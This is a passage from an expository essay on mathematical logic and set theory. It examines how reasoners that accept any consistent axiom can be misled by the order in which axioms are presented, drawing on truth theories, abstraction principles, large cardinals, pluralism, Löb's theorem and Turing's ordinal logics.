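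Incurvati and Murzi extend the result to sets. The naive principle of set theory states that for every condition there is a set of exactly the things that meet it. Russell's paradox refutes it, because the set of all things that are not members of themselves would have to be a member of itself if and only if it was not. W. V. O. Quine and Laurence Goldstein wanted to restrict the principle as little as possible. But here too, two instances can each be consistent and contradict each other:

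1. There is a set of all things.
2. For every set z, there is a set of those members of z that are not members of themselves.

If z is the set of all things, the second instance gives Russell's set, so a reasoner who has accepted either instance must reject the other. George Boolos found that every sentence φ is equivalent to some instance, given that there is an empty set. The instance states that there is a set of exactly those x for which φ is false and x is not a member of itself. If φ is false, this would be Russell's set, which cannot exist. If φ is true, nothing meets the condition, so the set is empty.

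Horwich later proposed a definite way of choosing the instances, although the set it gives is not maximal. Oms, in *Minimalism, Supervaluations and Fixed Points*, describes his new proposal, which starts with a language that lacks the word "true" and adds it in levels. The theory accepts the instance for a sentence only when facts at lower levels already settle whether the sentence holds. Philosophers call such sentences grounded. The liar sentence never qualifies, and the order in which a presenter shows the instances makes no difference. (Oms has to work with sentences of a formal language, as McGee did, whereas Horwich himself applies "true" to propositions, so both results concern a model of his theory.)

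A drawback of the new proposal is that the resulting theory is weak. The simplest formal version that Oms considers does not include instances for general claims such as "every sentence of the form 'if p, then p' is true". A stronger version still lacks the law that a conjunction is true exactly when both its parts are. Oms recovers that law by considering only interpretations of "true" on which, for every sentence, either it or its negation is true, but not both. Some laws about "all" still fail.

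Even this theory does not settle the sentence "This sentence is true". We could add it without contradiction, but Oms thinks that wanting a larger theory is a poor reason to claim that we know it. He recommends that Horwich keep the levels and drop the demand for a maximal set. Zhang and Horsten suggest replacing Horwich's theory with one called TB, which contains only unproblematic instances and has axioms that a program can list. Following McGee, Incurvati and Murzi conclude more broadly that some positive account of truth or of sets has to guide the choice of instances.

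### Abstraction principles

The other proposal is about how we know mathematics. Frege hoped to derive arithmetic from logic, and in the 1980s the philosopher Crispin Wright revived the project from a different starting point, Hume's Principle. Under this principle, the number of Fs equals the number of Gs if and only if we can pair the Fs with the Gs one to one. Together with second-order logic, which has quantifiers for properties as well as objects, it yields all the usual axioms of arithmetic. Wright and his allies, the neo-Fregeans, argue that anyone who understands "the number of" can know the principle without observation or any special intuition of numbers.

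An abstraction principle introduces a kind of object by stating when two such objects are identical. Hume's Principle does this for numbers, and Frege's own axiom, Basic Law V, does it for the extensions of concepts. Under Basic Law V, the concepts F and G have the same extension if and only if exactly the same things are F and G. This leads to Russell's paradox, so a neo-Fregean needs a way to tell good abstraction principles from bad ones, and might begin by accepting all the consistent ones.

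Weir (2003), in *Neo-Fregeanism*, explains why this fails, using a construction by the philosopher Richard Heck. Let P be any sentence that does not mention the new objects, and consider the principle

the α of F = the α of G ↔ (P, or exactly the same things are F and G).

If P is true, the right-hand side is always true, and the principle requires only that all properties share a single α, which is harmless. If P is false, the principle becomes Basic Law V, which is inconsistent. So the principle implies P, and it is satisfiable exactly when P is. McGee's sentence B and Boolos's set work the same way. By choosing P, a presenter can offer two satisfiable abstraction principles that contradict each other, one requiring a countable infinity of objects and the other an uncountable infinity.

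Hume's Principle also has rivals. *The Nuisance Principle in Infinite Settings* (Ebels-Duggan 2015) discusses the best-known one, the Nuisance Principle, which is satisfiable in second-order logic by itself but not together with Hume's Principle. A reasoner who accepted the Nuisance Principle first could not then accept Hume's Principle. According to *Abstraction Principles and the Classification of Second-Order Equivalence Relations* (2018), a neo-Fregean who expects good principles to be jointly consistent must reject whatever is inconsistent with Hume's Principle. This gives neo-Fregeans the answer they want, but only because they start with Hume's Principle.

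Wright first replied that a mathematical principle must be conservative, meaning that it should not let us prove anything new about objects other than the ones it introduces. A principle that holds only in finite universes fails this test, because it limits how many physical objects there can be. Hume's Principle passes. Weir shows, however, that conservative principles can contradict one another. A principle is unbounded if, however large a universe we consider, the principle holds in some larger one. Every unbounded principle is conservative, because we can add new objects to any previously possible situation until the universe has a suitable size, then use those objects as the ones the principle introduces, leaving the old ones unchanged. Some infinite sizes come immediately after a smaller size and others do not, and there are arbitrarily large sizes of each kind. Weir constructs one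 principle that holds only in infinite universes whose size is of the first kind, and another that holds only in those whose size is of the second. Both are unbounded and hence conservative, but no universe satisfies both.

Wright suggested further conditions, including one called modesty, under which a principle's consequences for the universe as a whole must be justified by its consequences for its own objects. Weir finds these conditions ad hoc but prefers a simpler suggestion of Wright's, to reject any conservative principle that conflicts with another conservative principle. He proves that the surviving principles are exactly the stable ones. A principle is stable if, for some size, it holds in all universes at least that large and in no smaller ones. Two stable principles cannot conflict, since both hold in any universe large enough for each. A reasoner who accepted only stable principles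 would therefore reach the same beliefs in whatever order a presenter offered any finite number of them. *Relative Categoricity and Abstraction Principles* (2014) reports that the philosopher Roy Cook recommends a related criterion, strong stability.

To find out which principles are stable, the reasoner still needs a theory of which infinite sizes exist. Weir imagines five mathematicians who each build a set theory on a different abstraction principle. Angus believes that all sets are finite. Calum believes in a universe as large as a certain very large infinite number. Dervla and Ewan believe in still larger universes, but Dervla can prove that the general form of CH, which covers all infinite sets, is false, while Ewan can prove it true. All five can use the same definition of an acceptable principle, yet each can prove that their own principle is acceptable and the others are not. Which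 new principles pass the test therefore depends on which one the reasoner accepted first.

A neo-Fregean could answer that Calum, say, can know things without first refuting every rival. Weir agrees, but asks why Calum's principle is true by virtue of the meaning of "set" and Ewan's is not, when each follows his own principle equally faithfully. If the answer is that Calum's universe exists and Ewan's does not, Calum's understanding of "set" does not explain how he knows that. If the answer is that Calum's theory is more useful to science, neo-Fregeans have conceded the point to the empiricists they oppose.

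Weir considers weakening the logic to save part of the project. With first-order logic, all first-order abstraction principles are consistent together, so the reasoner can accept them all in any order, but they yield only about as much arithmetic as Robinson arithmetic. *The Strength of Abstraction with Predicative Comprehension* (2014) examines a related option, second-order logic with limits on which properties exist. In that logic, contradictions return when one applies abstraction repeatedly, and one again has to sort good principles from bad. Weir also considers the view that each consistent abstraction principle is true of its own universe, and that these universes depend on the mind. The order of presentation would then affect which universe the reasoner was describing, without making any of its beliefs false. But neo-Fregeans hold that mathematical truth is as objective as truth in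 the sciences, and that it concerns a single universe.

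## How set theorists choose between incompatible axioms

Weir's five mathematicians each trust a different theory of which infinite sizes exist, and ZFC cannot settle which of them is right. Real set theorists face the same problem. They have proposed many axioms to add to ZFC, and some of the best-known contradict each other, although nobody has found a contradiction in any one of them alone. If set theorists used only the consistency rule, they would have to keep whichever proposal happened to come first. Most of them look for further reasons to choose one axiom over another, but some philosophers argue that none are needed.

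### V = L and measurable cardinals

Set theorists picture the universe of sets, V, as growing in stages. Stage 0 is empty, and each later stage contains every subset of the one before. The numbers that count the stages, called ordinals, continue past 0, 1, 2 and so on into the infinite. Adding only the definable subsets at each stage gives L, the collection of Gödel's constructible sets. The axiom of constructibility, V = L, is the claim that there are no other sets, and CH follows from it.

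A measurable cardinal is an uncountable size κ for which we can sort every subset of a set of that size as large or small under three rules. Exactly one of each subset and its complement is large, single points are small, and combining fewer than κ small sets always gives a small set. The statement that such a size exists is a large cardinal axiom, meaning that it posits an infinity too large for ZFC to prove it exists.

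Dana Scott proved in 1961 that V = L rules out measurable cardinals. Aguilera, Bagaria and Lücke (2024), in *Large cardinals, structural reflection, and the HOD Conjecture*, explain the result in terms of elementary embeddings. An elementary embedding j sends each set x to a set j(x) and preserves truth, so whatever holds of x in the first collection holds of j(x) in the second. If κ is measurable, there is an elementary embedding of V into a collection M that contains every ordinal, and κ is the first ordinal that j moves. Suppose that V = L and that κ is the smallest measurable cardinal. A contradiction follows in three steps:

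1. Since j preserves truth, every set in M is constructible in M. M also contains every ordinal, so it includes all the stages of L. Therefore M = L = V.
2. κ is the smallest measurable cardinal in V, so j(κ) is the smallest one in M.
3. M and V are the same, so j(κ) = κ. But j moves κ.

Most set theorists who take a side reject V = L. The philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane, in *Mathematics and Metaphilosophy*, traces the usual reason to Gödel, who thought the axiom settled open questions the wrong way. But Ronald Jensen finds the axiom attractive and asks why someone who believes in sets should feel obliged to posit ever larger ones. Monroe Eskew points out that it settles nearly all mathematical questions and asks why nobody has pushed harder to adopt it.

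### CH and the proper forcing axiom

CH also has a rival, the proper forcing axiom (PFA), which implies more than that CH is false. Cohen's method of forcing adds to a structure a new object that meets a list of requirements, such as "differ from this real number at some digit". A forcing axiom states that for many such systems of requirements, the universe already contains an object that meets them, provided the list is not too long. PFA states this for a very wide class of systems and for lists as long as the first uncountable cardinal.

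The proper forcing axiom (PFA) contradicts the continuum hypothesis (CH). If CH were true, a list whose length is the first uncountable cardinal could include every real number. But PFA implies that every list of that length leaves out some real number. Set theorists have also proved that, under PFA, the size of the continuum is the second uncountable cardinal, so exactly one infinite size lies between that of the natural numbers and that of the real numbers.

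### Which of these choices affect arithmetic

As we saw, adding CH or its negation to ZFC yields no new theorems about the natural numbers, so neither can give the reasoner a false theorem of arithmetic. The same is true of V = L because, like CH, it holds among the constructible sets.

ZFC together with either a measurable cardinal or PFA proves Con(ZFC), a statement about numbers that ZFC alone does not prove. Con(ZFC) is true if ZFC is consistent, but a consistent axiom that proves new statements about numbers could in principle prove false ones.

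Someone who accepts V = L has to deny that measurable cardinals exist, but they can still accept everything that measurable cardinals imply about the natural numbers. For instance, they can believe that ZFC plus a measurable cardinal is consistent. Any arithmetical statement that is consistent with ZFC is also consistent with ZFC plus V = L, by the same argument that allowed us to add CH. So if the presenter shows the reasoner V = L first, the reasoner has to reject measurable cardinals but need not reject any truth about the natural numbers.

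### An axiom that set theory had to give up

Many large cardinal axioms state that V has an elementary embedding into some collection M, and they become stronger as M becomes more like V. In his 1968 Berkeley thesis, William Reinhardt proposed taking M to be V itself. Aguilera and colleagues describe this as a proposal for the ultimate large cardinal axiom, but Kenneth Kunen refuted the axiom in 1971.

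His argument is short. Suppose that j is an elementary embedding of V into V and that κ is the first ordinal it moves.

1. Applying j repeatedly gives κ, j(κ), j(j(κ)) and so on, each larger than the last. Let λ be the first ordinal above all of them. Then j(λ) = λ.
2. Paul Erdős and András Hajnal had constructed a function f that assigns an ordinal below λ to each countably infinite set of such ordinals. If we choose any λ of the ordinals below λ, f takes every value below λ on the countable sets drawn from our choice alone.
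3. Since j preserves truth and j(λ) = λ, the function j(f) has the same property. Choose the ordinals j(α) for α below λ. Some countable set s of these has j(f)(s) = κ.
4. Let t be the set of ordinals that j sends into s. Because t is countable, j(t) is exactly s. So κ = j(f)(j(t)) = j(f(t)), which means that j sends some ordinal to κ.
5. But j leaves every ordinal below κ where it is and sends κ and everything above it to ordinals above κ. It sends nothing to κ.

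Reinhardt's axiom looked like the natural end of a successful series, and a reasoner using the practical rule could easily have accepted it in 1968, though a search can find this kind of error. Set theorists responded by retreating to slightly weaker axioms. Kunen's proof rules out an embedding of stage λ + 2 into itself, and the strongest axioms they still study with ZFC, called I3, I2, I1 and I0 in order of increasing strength, fall just short of what the proof rules out.

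Step 2 uses the axiom of choice (AC), which states that for any collection of non-empty sets that do not overlap, there is a set containing exactly one member of each. ZF is ZFC without this axiom. If ZF is consistent with Reinhardt's axiom, then a reasoner who starts from ZF and sees Reinhardt's axiom first will accept it and reject choice, while one who sees choice first will accept choice and reject Reinhardt's axiom. Set theorists usually prefer choice, and Joan Bagaria gives a reason in IFLScience's *Oops Newly Discovered Infinities Might Have Broken the Mathematical Universe*, which is that most areas of mathematics need it. *Inconsistency of Reinhardt cardinals with ZF* (2026), a preprint, presents a purported proof that Reinhardt's axiom is inconsistent with ZF, even without choice. If the proof is correct, the reasoner should reject Reinhardt's axiom whichever axiom it sees first.

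### Judging an axiom by its consequences

Bagaria's reason concerns what an axiom is good for, and Bertrand Russell defended this way of judging axioms in 1907. Ash and Clarke-Doane, in *Intuition and Observation*, quote Russell's view that we believe axioms because we can see that their consequences are true, much as physicists believe laws because they fit observations. Gödel agreed. The axiom of choice, for example, implies that if two sets differ in size, one is larger, which seems right. But it also implies that we can cut a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls, each the size of the original, and that doesn't seem right. We have to weigh such results against each other.

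Ash and Clarke-Doane accept that mathematicians reason this way but deny that it works as well as it does in science. Physicists who disagree about whether dark matter exists agree about the observations that each theory must explain, whereas people who work on the foundations of mathematics disagree about the data as well. Some find the consequences of V = L so implausible that they count them as evidence against it. Harvey Friedman replied that many mathematicians, himself included, have no direct intuition about complicated sets of real numbers.

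Peter Koellner has supported projective determinacy by citing its wide acceptance among the set theorists who know the case for it. This axiom, which contradicts V = L, states that one player always has a winning strategy in certain infinite games defined using sets of real numbers. Ash and Clarke-Doane answer that a mathematician's intuitions often depend on where they studied and with whom. They note that Koellner studied with Hugh Woodin, the axiom's most prominent advocate, and wonder whether he would have the same intuitions if he had studied with Jensen. On this account, a graduate supervisor acts as a presenter, influencing which axioms a student finds intuitive. However, Ash and Clarke-Doane's evidence is a collection of quotations, which shows that experts disagree but not how many would still disagree after seeing the same theorems.

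Some consequences of an axiom can be checked without intuition, since a calculation will eventually refute any axiom that implies a false universal sentence. In *Meta-mathematics*, a post to the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, Chow (2022) suggests that physical experiments, including running computers, can give persuasive evidence only about universal sentences. He also distinguishes believing an axiom from using it. Number theorists routinely prove results that assume the generalised Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers, without calling it an axiom or claiming to know it. Chow thinks that mathematicians might adopt a new axiom of set theory in the same way if it produced enough interesting results, but that hardly anyone now wants to be persuaded that such an axiom is true.

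### Strength and agreement

Another test compares axioms by consistency strength. One theory has greater consistency strength than another if it proves that the other is consistent. The set theorist Joel David Hamkins observes that, given two familiar large cardinal axioms, ZFC with one of them generally proves that ZFC with the other is consistent. He asks why the axioms can be ordered this way when they come from such different subjects. Measurable cardinals arose in measure theory, and Ramsey cardinals in problems about colouring graphs.

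As we go up the ordering, each theory proves all the universal sentences of arithmetic that the weaker ones prove. To see why, suppose that a theory U proves Con(T), and that T proves some universal sentence π. U proves that if π were false, T would also refute it by calculation and so be inconsistent. Since U also proves that T is consistent, it proves π. It follows that no two theories in the ordering can contradict each other about whether a program runs forever.

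In practice the agreement extends to all of arithmetic, even for theories that contradict each other about sets. ZFC + V = L proves the same arithmetical statements as ZFC, so ZFC with a measurable cardinal proves all of them too. To show that PFA is consistent, set theorists start with a universe containing a very large cardinal, called a supercompact, and use forcing. Since forcing leaves arithmetic unchanged, everything PFA proves about the natural numbers follows from ZFC and a supercompact cardinal.

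If two candidate axioms disagreed about arithmetic, at least one of them would be wrong. Their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, because it follows largely from the methods that connect them. The agreement is also limited to "natural" theories, a term nobody has precisely defined. For example, ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC) is consistent but disagrees about arithmetic with ZFC plus a measurable cardinal. Set theorists would not propose it as a foundation for mathematics, but someone presenting axioms to the reasoner might.

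The ordering also means that a contradiction derived from a weak axiom would refute every stronger one, so each year that no one finds a contradiction in the strongest axioms counts a little in favour of all the weaker ones. The ordering does not help with CH, since ZFC + CH and ZFC + ¬CH are each consistent exactly when ZFC is.

### Exacting cardinals

Recent work has made the ordering look less tidy. Aguilera and colleagues introduced two new kinds of large cardinal, called exacting and ultraexacting. To define them, take any stage of the universe beyond stage λ. The cardinal λ is exacting if that stage always has a part X with these properties:

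- X contains λ and everything in stage λ, and the same statements hold of its members in X as in the whole stage.
- Some elementary embedding of X into the whole stage leaves λ fixed but moves an ordinal below it.

For an ultraexacting cardinal, X must also contain the part of the embedding that acts on stage λ. Axioms asserting that such cardinals exist are weakened forms of axioms that contradict the axiom of choice. Kunen's theorem does not rule them out because X need not be the whole stage.

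If ZFC is consistent with I0, it is also consistent with an ultraexacting cardinal. A measurable cardinal is far weaker than I0. But from ZFC with an ultraexacting cardinal and a measurable cardinal above it, we can prove that ZFC is consistent with unboundedly many I0 embeddings. The two axioms together are much stronger than I0 even though neither is stronger alone, so we cannot judge how safe it is to accept both from the strength of each.

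A worse possibility is that two large cardinal axioms contradict each other. The possible conflict involves HOD, the collection of sets that we can define from ordinals and whose members, members of members and so on we can also define from ordinals. Every earlier large cardinal axiom compatible with choice is also compatible with the statement that all sets belong to HOD, but the existence of an exacting cardinal contradicts that statement. Woodin proved that if there is an extendible cardinal, an older kind much larger than a measurable cardinal, then V, the universe of all sets, is either very close to HOD or very far from it. His HOD Conjecture is that ZFC with an extendible cardinal proves that V is close. Aguilera and colleagues show that an exacting cardinal above an extendible one would put V far from HOD, so if the conjecture is true, no exacting cardinal can exist above an extendible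 one.

So either ZFC is consistent with an exacting cardinal above an extendible one, and the HOD Conjecture is false, or the two axioms are incompatible in that order, even though each on its own is consistent with ZFC if I0 is. Aguilera and colleagues think that set theorists would have to revise their picture of large infinities in either case. The order matters because, according to *The Contingent HOD Dichotomy* (2026), an exacting cardinal below an extendible one is consistent with V being close to HOD if I2 is consistent.

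The HOD Conjecture is an existential sentence, since it states that a certain proof exists. If it is true, a search will find the proof. Its negation is a statement of consistency, and proving that takes assumptions whose own consistency people may doubt. Aguilera and colleagues derive the consistency of the disputed combination from choiceless axioms like Reinhardt's, which the 2026 preprint claims to refute.

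Gabriel Goldberg replied in 2026, and *On cover exacting cardinals* (Lücke and Poveda, 2026) describes his argument. He and Blue defined a stronger version of the new axiom, called cover exacting, and argued that most of the reasons for accepting exacting cardinals support it equally well. The stronger axiom is consistent if I0 is, but Blue and Goldberg proved that no cover exacting cardinal can lie above an extendible one. Goldberg concludes that if we use the term "large cardinal" broadly enough, large cardinal axioms do contradict each other, so showing that each is consistent does not justify combining them. Lücke and Poveda then gave a simpler proof of a stronger result, with a much weaker kind of cardinal in place of the extendible one.

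Cover exacting cardinals thus present set theorists with a choice like the one between CH and its negation, except that it took a theorem to discover this one. The result weakens the argument that, because both are natural and consistent, exacting cardinals themselves are compatible with extendible cardinals below them, but it does not show that the two conflict.

### Pluralism

Set theorists may not need to choose. Mathematical pluralism is the view that almost every consistent mathematical theory is true of some part of mathematical reality. Pluralists take geometry as their model. In Euclid's geometry, exactly one line through a given point is parallel to a given line that does not pass through it, while other geometries have many such parallels or none. Few people now think that only one of these geometries is true as pure mathematics, because each describes a different kind of line.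 Pluralists say the same about set theory, where people who accept the axiom of choice correctly describe sets, and people who deny it correctly describe other objects, which we can call sets*.

If pluralism is true, the two reasoners who disagree about CH are describing different universes, and neither has a false belief. Ash and Clarke-Doane think the only remaining question is the practical one of which concept of set to use for a given purpose. A presenter could still steer the reasoner to a concept that serves the reasoner's purposes badly.

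Clarke-Doane has argued that pluralism also explains how our mathematical beliefs can be reliable. The philosopher James Andrew Smith, in *Safety and Pluralism in Mathematics*, sets out the argument and criticises it. It uses the idea of a safe belief. My belief about some question is safe if I could not easily have reached a false answer to it by the method I actually used. If I read the time from a well-kept phone, my belief is safe, even if I might easily have asked a stranger who lies about the time. The argument then runs as follows:

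1. We could easily have accepted different axioms, for example if we had read other books or gone to another university.
2. If there is only one universe of sets, most of those other axioms are false, so our beliefs could easily have been false.
3. If pluralism is true, we would have believed something true about other objects instead, so our beliefs are safe.

Smith objects to the third step. Suppose I accept the axiom of choice but could easily have been an expert in the foundations of mathematics who denies it and firmly rejects pluralism. If someone suggests that this expert is only talking about sets*, he replies that he means sets, the same things that other people say satisfy the axiom. If we take him at his word, he has a false belief about sets. Since I could easily have been him, my belief is not safe.

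A pluralist can reply that this expert is mistaken about what he believes. Smith thinks this reply needs two strong principles: nobody who fully understands an arithmetically sound theory can deny it, and nobody who understands it can refuse to believe it. Some philosophers accept similar principles about logic. Jared Warren holds that we should reinterpret people who reject a law of classical logic, since otherwise we would be interpreting them as absurdly irrational. Smith finds it more plausible to take experts at their word, unless their other behaviour shows that they do not mean it. He also considers the reply that words have public meanings, so the expert's sentence must mean what a pluralist would mean by it. But the expert would explain the sentence differently from a pluralist if asked, and Smith counts that as strong evidence that the expert means something different.

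The pluralist might instead reply that she and the other expert use different methods. She accepts a theory when it passes a test for soundness, while he must use some further method to reject theories that pass, so his errors do not make her beliefs unsafe. Smith answers that real pluralists did not come to believe ZFC, or pluralism, by applying that test alone. They weighed philosophical arguments, as the other expert did, and it is hard to say whether two people who weigh such arguments are using the same method. Smith allows that a "rather unreflective" pluralist, who accepts whatever passes the test and can give no reason why, might have safe beliefs.

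The reasoner in our examples closely resembles that unreflective pluralist. It doesn't weigh arguments or reject theories on philosophical grounds, so most of Smith's criticism does not apply to it. But it tests theories for consistency, while Smith's exception is for someone who tests them for soundness.

### Consistency is itself a question about numbers

PA + ¬Con(PA), which adds to Peano arithmetic (PA) the claim that PA is inconsistent, is itself consistent. A pluralist who counted every consistent theory as true of its own subject would have to count this one as true too. Clarke-Doane explains that the structures it describes contain a "proof" of 0 = 1 that is infinitely long from our point of view but finite according to the theory. If such a theory were as good as PA, there would be no single fact about what is finite, what counts as a proof, or which theories are consistent. Pluralism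 would then be unclear, since it relies on the notion of a consistent theory.

Clarke-Doane therefore limits his pluralism to arithmetically sound theories. Smith reports that he finds a plurality of notions of proof and consistency "too much to swallow". With this restriction, the pluralist can keep the view but must give up the claim that the consistency rule cannot mislead, because she now agrees that a reasoner who accepts ¬Con(PA) has a false belief. The pluralist also cannot approve axioms one at a time, because two axioms that separately imply no false statement about numbers can together imply one, as CH and D did in the three-statement example. And by Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic expresses the test for arithmetical soundness that she would need.

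Pluralists have offered several answers. Clarke-Doane suggests, without claiming a proof, that we could not easily have had inconsistent or unsound beliefs. He cites mathematicians' failure to find a contradiction, the success of mathematics in science and our understanding of the structures that our theories describe. He also conjectures that evolution gave us a reliable ability to tell what follows from what. That ability would help us notice contradictions, but PA + ¬Con(PA) has none, and the failure to find one is no evidence that the theory is sound. Only the considerations about science and about the structures could count against it, and a reasoner who follows the consistency rule ignores both.

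A bolder answer is to reinterpret the troublesome theories as well. Ash and Clarke-Doane mention the idea that a theory like ZF + ¬Con(ZF) attributes some other property, "shinconsistency", to some other axioms, rather than inconsistency to ZF. Someone who believes the theory would then be right about those other axioms. But suppose a programmer asks this believer whether a real computer searching for a contradiction in ZF will ever stop. The programmer needs an answer about ordinary numbers, and the believer would be wrong to say "yes".

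The remaining option is to combine pluralism about sets with the view that every arithmetical question has a single correct answer. Clarke-Doane discusses such a view, on which only the axioms of arithmetic could misdescribe their subject. It fits the mathematics well, since CH and its negation have the same consequences for the natural numbers. On this view, the order in which axioms are presented does no harm when it only determines whether the reasoner accepts CH or its negation. But the reasoner still needs some protection against false statements about numbers, which a consistency requirement does not provide.

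## A reasoner who adds its own consistency as an axiom

A reasoner who starts with PA and is shown ¬Con(PA) before Con(PA) ends up with a false belief about numbers. If it accepts Con(PA) before the presenter shows it anything, its beliefs remain sound and it will reject ¬Con(PA). But the presenter can then offer ¬Con(PA + Con(PA)), which is also false. By the second incompleteness theorem, this statement is consistent with PA + Con(PA), so the reasoner accepts it. The reasoner can't solve this problem by adding a single axiom stating that all its beliefs, including that axiom, are consistent, because such an axiom makes its beliefs inconsistent.

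### An axiom that covers itself

By Gödel's method there is a sentence C for which PA proves

C ↔ Con(PA + C).

Suppose the reasoner adds C to PA to get a theory S. S contains PA, an algorithm can recognise its axioms, and it proves Con(S) because C is an axiom. By the second theorem, S is inconsistent. Gödel's argument also shows how to derive the contradiction. S proves its own Gödel sentence G from Con(S), then proves that G is provable in S, which implies ¬G.

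Since PA + C is inconsistent, PA proves ¬C, and a reasoner using the ideal rule rejects C. One using the practical rule may accept it if the search is short, although anyone who knows Gödel's argument can write the contradiction down. (A reasoner who screens its proofs for contradictions before counting them can escape this argument, because its notion of proof violates Löb's conditions.)

Adding Con(PA) to PA is harmless because Con(PA) is about PA alone, without the new axiom. But a reasoner can safely add the consistency of its earlier beliefs only if it starts from a good theory. The misled reasoner's theory M, which is PA + ¬Con(PA), is consistent, but M + Con(M) is not. A Σ1-sound starting theory avoids this inconsistency because it is consistent with every true universal sentence, including the one stating that the theory is consistent.

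### Löb's theorem

To say that PA + C is consistent is to say that PA does not prove ¬C. So ¬C is equivalent to Prov(¬C), the statement that PA proves ¬C. The logician Leon Henkin had asked whether PA proves sentences that are equivalent to their own provability. Martin Löb answered in 1955 with a more general theorem:

If PA ⊢ Prov(A) → A, then PA ⊢ A.

Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, remark that Löb's theorem is the second incompleteness theorem applied to PA + ¬A. Suppose that PA proves Prov(A) → A. Then PA + ¬A proves ¬Prov(A). PA also proves that if A is not provable in PA, then PA + ¬A is consistent. So PA + ¬A proves its own consistency. By the second incompleteness theorem it is therefore inconsistent, which means that PA proves A.

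The sentence Prov(A) → A states that if there is a proof of A in PA, then A is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this sentence only when it also proves A, even though the sentence seems to be the least a reasoner should believe about its own proofs. For example, if PA does not prove Goldbach's conjecture, then it also does not prove the sentence "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true."

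If a reasoner assumes Prov(A) → A for every sentence A, where Prov covers all its own proofs, including those that use this assumption, then it can prove every sentence, because Löb's theorem also holds for the enlarged theory. The reasoner can instead make the assumption only about PA's proofs. The resulting axioms, called the local reflection principles for PA, are true because PA is sound. They include Con(PA), which is the case where A is 0 = 1.

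### Past all the finite steps

A reasoner that cannot assert the consistency of all its beliefs at once can still keep adding the consistency of what it had before. Let T₀ be PA, and let each Tₖ₊₁ be Tₖ + Con(Tₖ). Every stage is sound, and by the second incompleteness theorem each new stage proves something the previous one does not. Let T_ω contain the axioms of all the finite stages, where ω is the first ordinal after 0, 1, 2 and so on. T_ω is also sound and doesn't prove Con(T_ω), so the reasoner can add that sentence to reach stage ω + 1.

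Con(T_ω) has to be a sentence of arithmetic, so it must describe the infinitely many axioms of T_ω through something like a program that lists them. Many programs list the same axioms, and PA may not be able to prove that they do. Walsh (2021), in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, points out that the definition so far therefore does not determine the theory at stage ω + 1.

Alan Turing dealt with this in 1939 by attaching theories to names of ordinals. Welch, in *Some Reflections on Alan Turing's Centenary*, describes a system of names due to Stephen Kleene, which works roughly as follows:

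- 0 names the ordinal 0.
- If a names an ordinal, suc(a) names the next one. Its theory is Tₐ + Con(Tₐ).
- If a program e, given 0, 1, 2 and so on, outputs names of larger and larger ordinals, lim(e) names the first ordinal above them all. Its theory combines the theories of all the names that e outputs.

A programmer can also write lim(e) for a program whose outputs do not keep growing. The notation then names no ordinal, but the rules still assign it a theory.

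### Goldbach's conjecture at stage ω + 1

Turing proved that for every true universal sentence there is a name of ω + 1 whose theory proves it. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the reasoner could therefore prove it just past the finite stages, but only by choosing a suitable name.

Let e be a program that, given n, tests whether every even number from 4 up to n is the sum of two primes. If so, e outputs the name of the finite ordinal n. Otherwise, it outputs suc(lim(e)). (A program can refer to its own code by a standard technique.) Let a = lim(e) and b = suc(a). Then T_b is T_a + Con(T_a).

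1. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, e outputs the names of 0, 1, 2 and so on. Then a names ω, and b names ω + 1.
2. If the conjecture is false, e outputs b for every n from the counterexample on. Then Tₐ contains the axioms of T_b, and one of those is Con(Tₐ). So Tₐ has an axiom stating its own consistency, and like S it is inconsistent.
3. PA can carry out the argument in step 2. It therefore proves that if Tₐ is consistent, Goldbach's conjecture is true.
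4. T_b contains PA and the axiom Con(Tₐ), so it proves Goldbach's conjecture.

Step 4 does not assume that the conjecture is true. If it is false, T_b still proves it, because T_b is then inconsistent and proves everything. The reasoner can rely on the proof only if it knows that b names ω + 1, which means knowing that e never finds a counterexample. If it runs e on the first million inputs and gets the names of the first million finite ordinals, it has only tested Goldbach's conjecture up to a million.

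Walsh quotes Turing's verdict: "This completeness theorem as usual is of no value." Turing's example was Fermat's last theorem, then unproved. He said one could prove it this way if it was true, but only by assuming its truth when one accepted the name. According to Welch, finding out whether something is a genuine name is generally harder than settling the original universal sentence.

A presenter can exploit this with a reasoner who adds the consistency of its beliefs as an axiom at every named stage without checking the names. The presenter picks any false universal sentence and supplies the corresponding name, and the reasoner's beliefs become inconsistent. The ideal consistency rule would prevent this, because Con(Tₐ) is a universal sentence and the ideal reasoner, starting from PA, accepts it exactly when it is true. However, such a reasoner could have tested Goldbach's conjecture directly.

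### Why the theory depends on the name

In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, Turing had hoped that the reasoner would need judgement only to recognise that a name was genuine, and could leave the rest to a machine. He also considered measuring a theorem's depth by the smallest ordinal that is enough to prove it. His completeness theorem spoils this measure, since every true universal sentence would have a depth of at most ω + 1.

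The measure would make more sense if a theory depended only on the ordinal and not on its name. Turing showed that such theories could not keep getting stronger. Let ω² be the first ordinal above every member of the sequence ω, ω + ω, ω + ω + ω and so on. Suppose the theory at ω² + 1 proves some sentence B that no earlier theory proves. Given any universal sentence, we can write a program that outputs names of the ordinals in this sequence until it finds a counterexample, then goes up one ordinal at a time. The program names ω² if the sentence is true and a smaller ordinal if it is false. The theory one stage after the named ordinal therefore proves B exactly when the universal sentence is true. By searching all these theories for proofs of B, a program could list the true universal sentences, which is impossible.

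For the same reason, no single name of ω + 1 gives a theory that proves every true universal sentence, so the reasoner needs different names for different sentences. Walsh considers whether natural names, the kind a mathematician would choose without a particular theorem in mind, might do better. But nobody has precisely defined a natural name, so this idea can't yet be stated as a precise conjecture.

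### Feferman's theorem

Even with genuine names, a reasoner who adds consistency statements cannot prove every truth of arithmetic. Each of these statements is a true universal sentence, and we have seen that PA together with all true universal sentences does not prove R, the true statement that PA proves no false existential sentence. So however many the reasoner adds, the presenter can still offer ¬R, and the reasoner will accept it.

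Turing's original progression added the local reflection principles at each step. He conjectured that some stage of it would prove any given arithmetical truth. Solomon Feferman refuted this in 1962, but showed that the conjecture becomes true with a stronger principle, called uniform reflection. For every property φ that the language can express, uniform reflection for T states:

For every number n, if T proves φ(n), then φ(n) is true.

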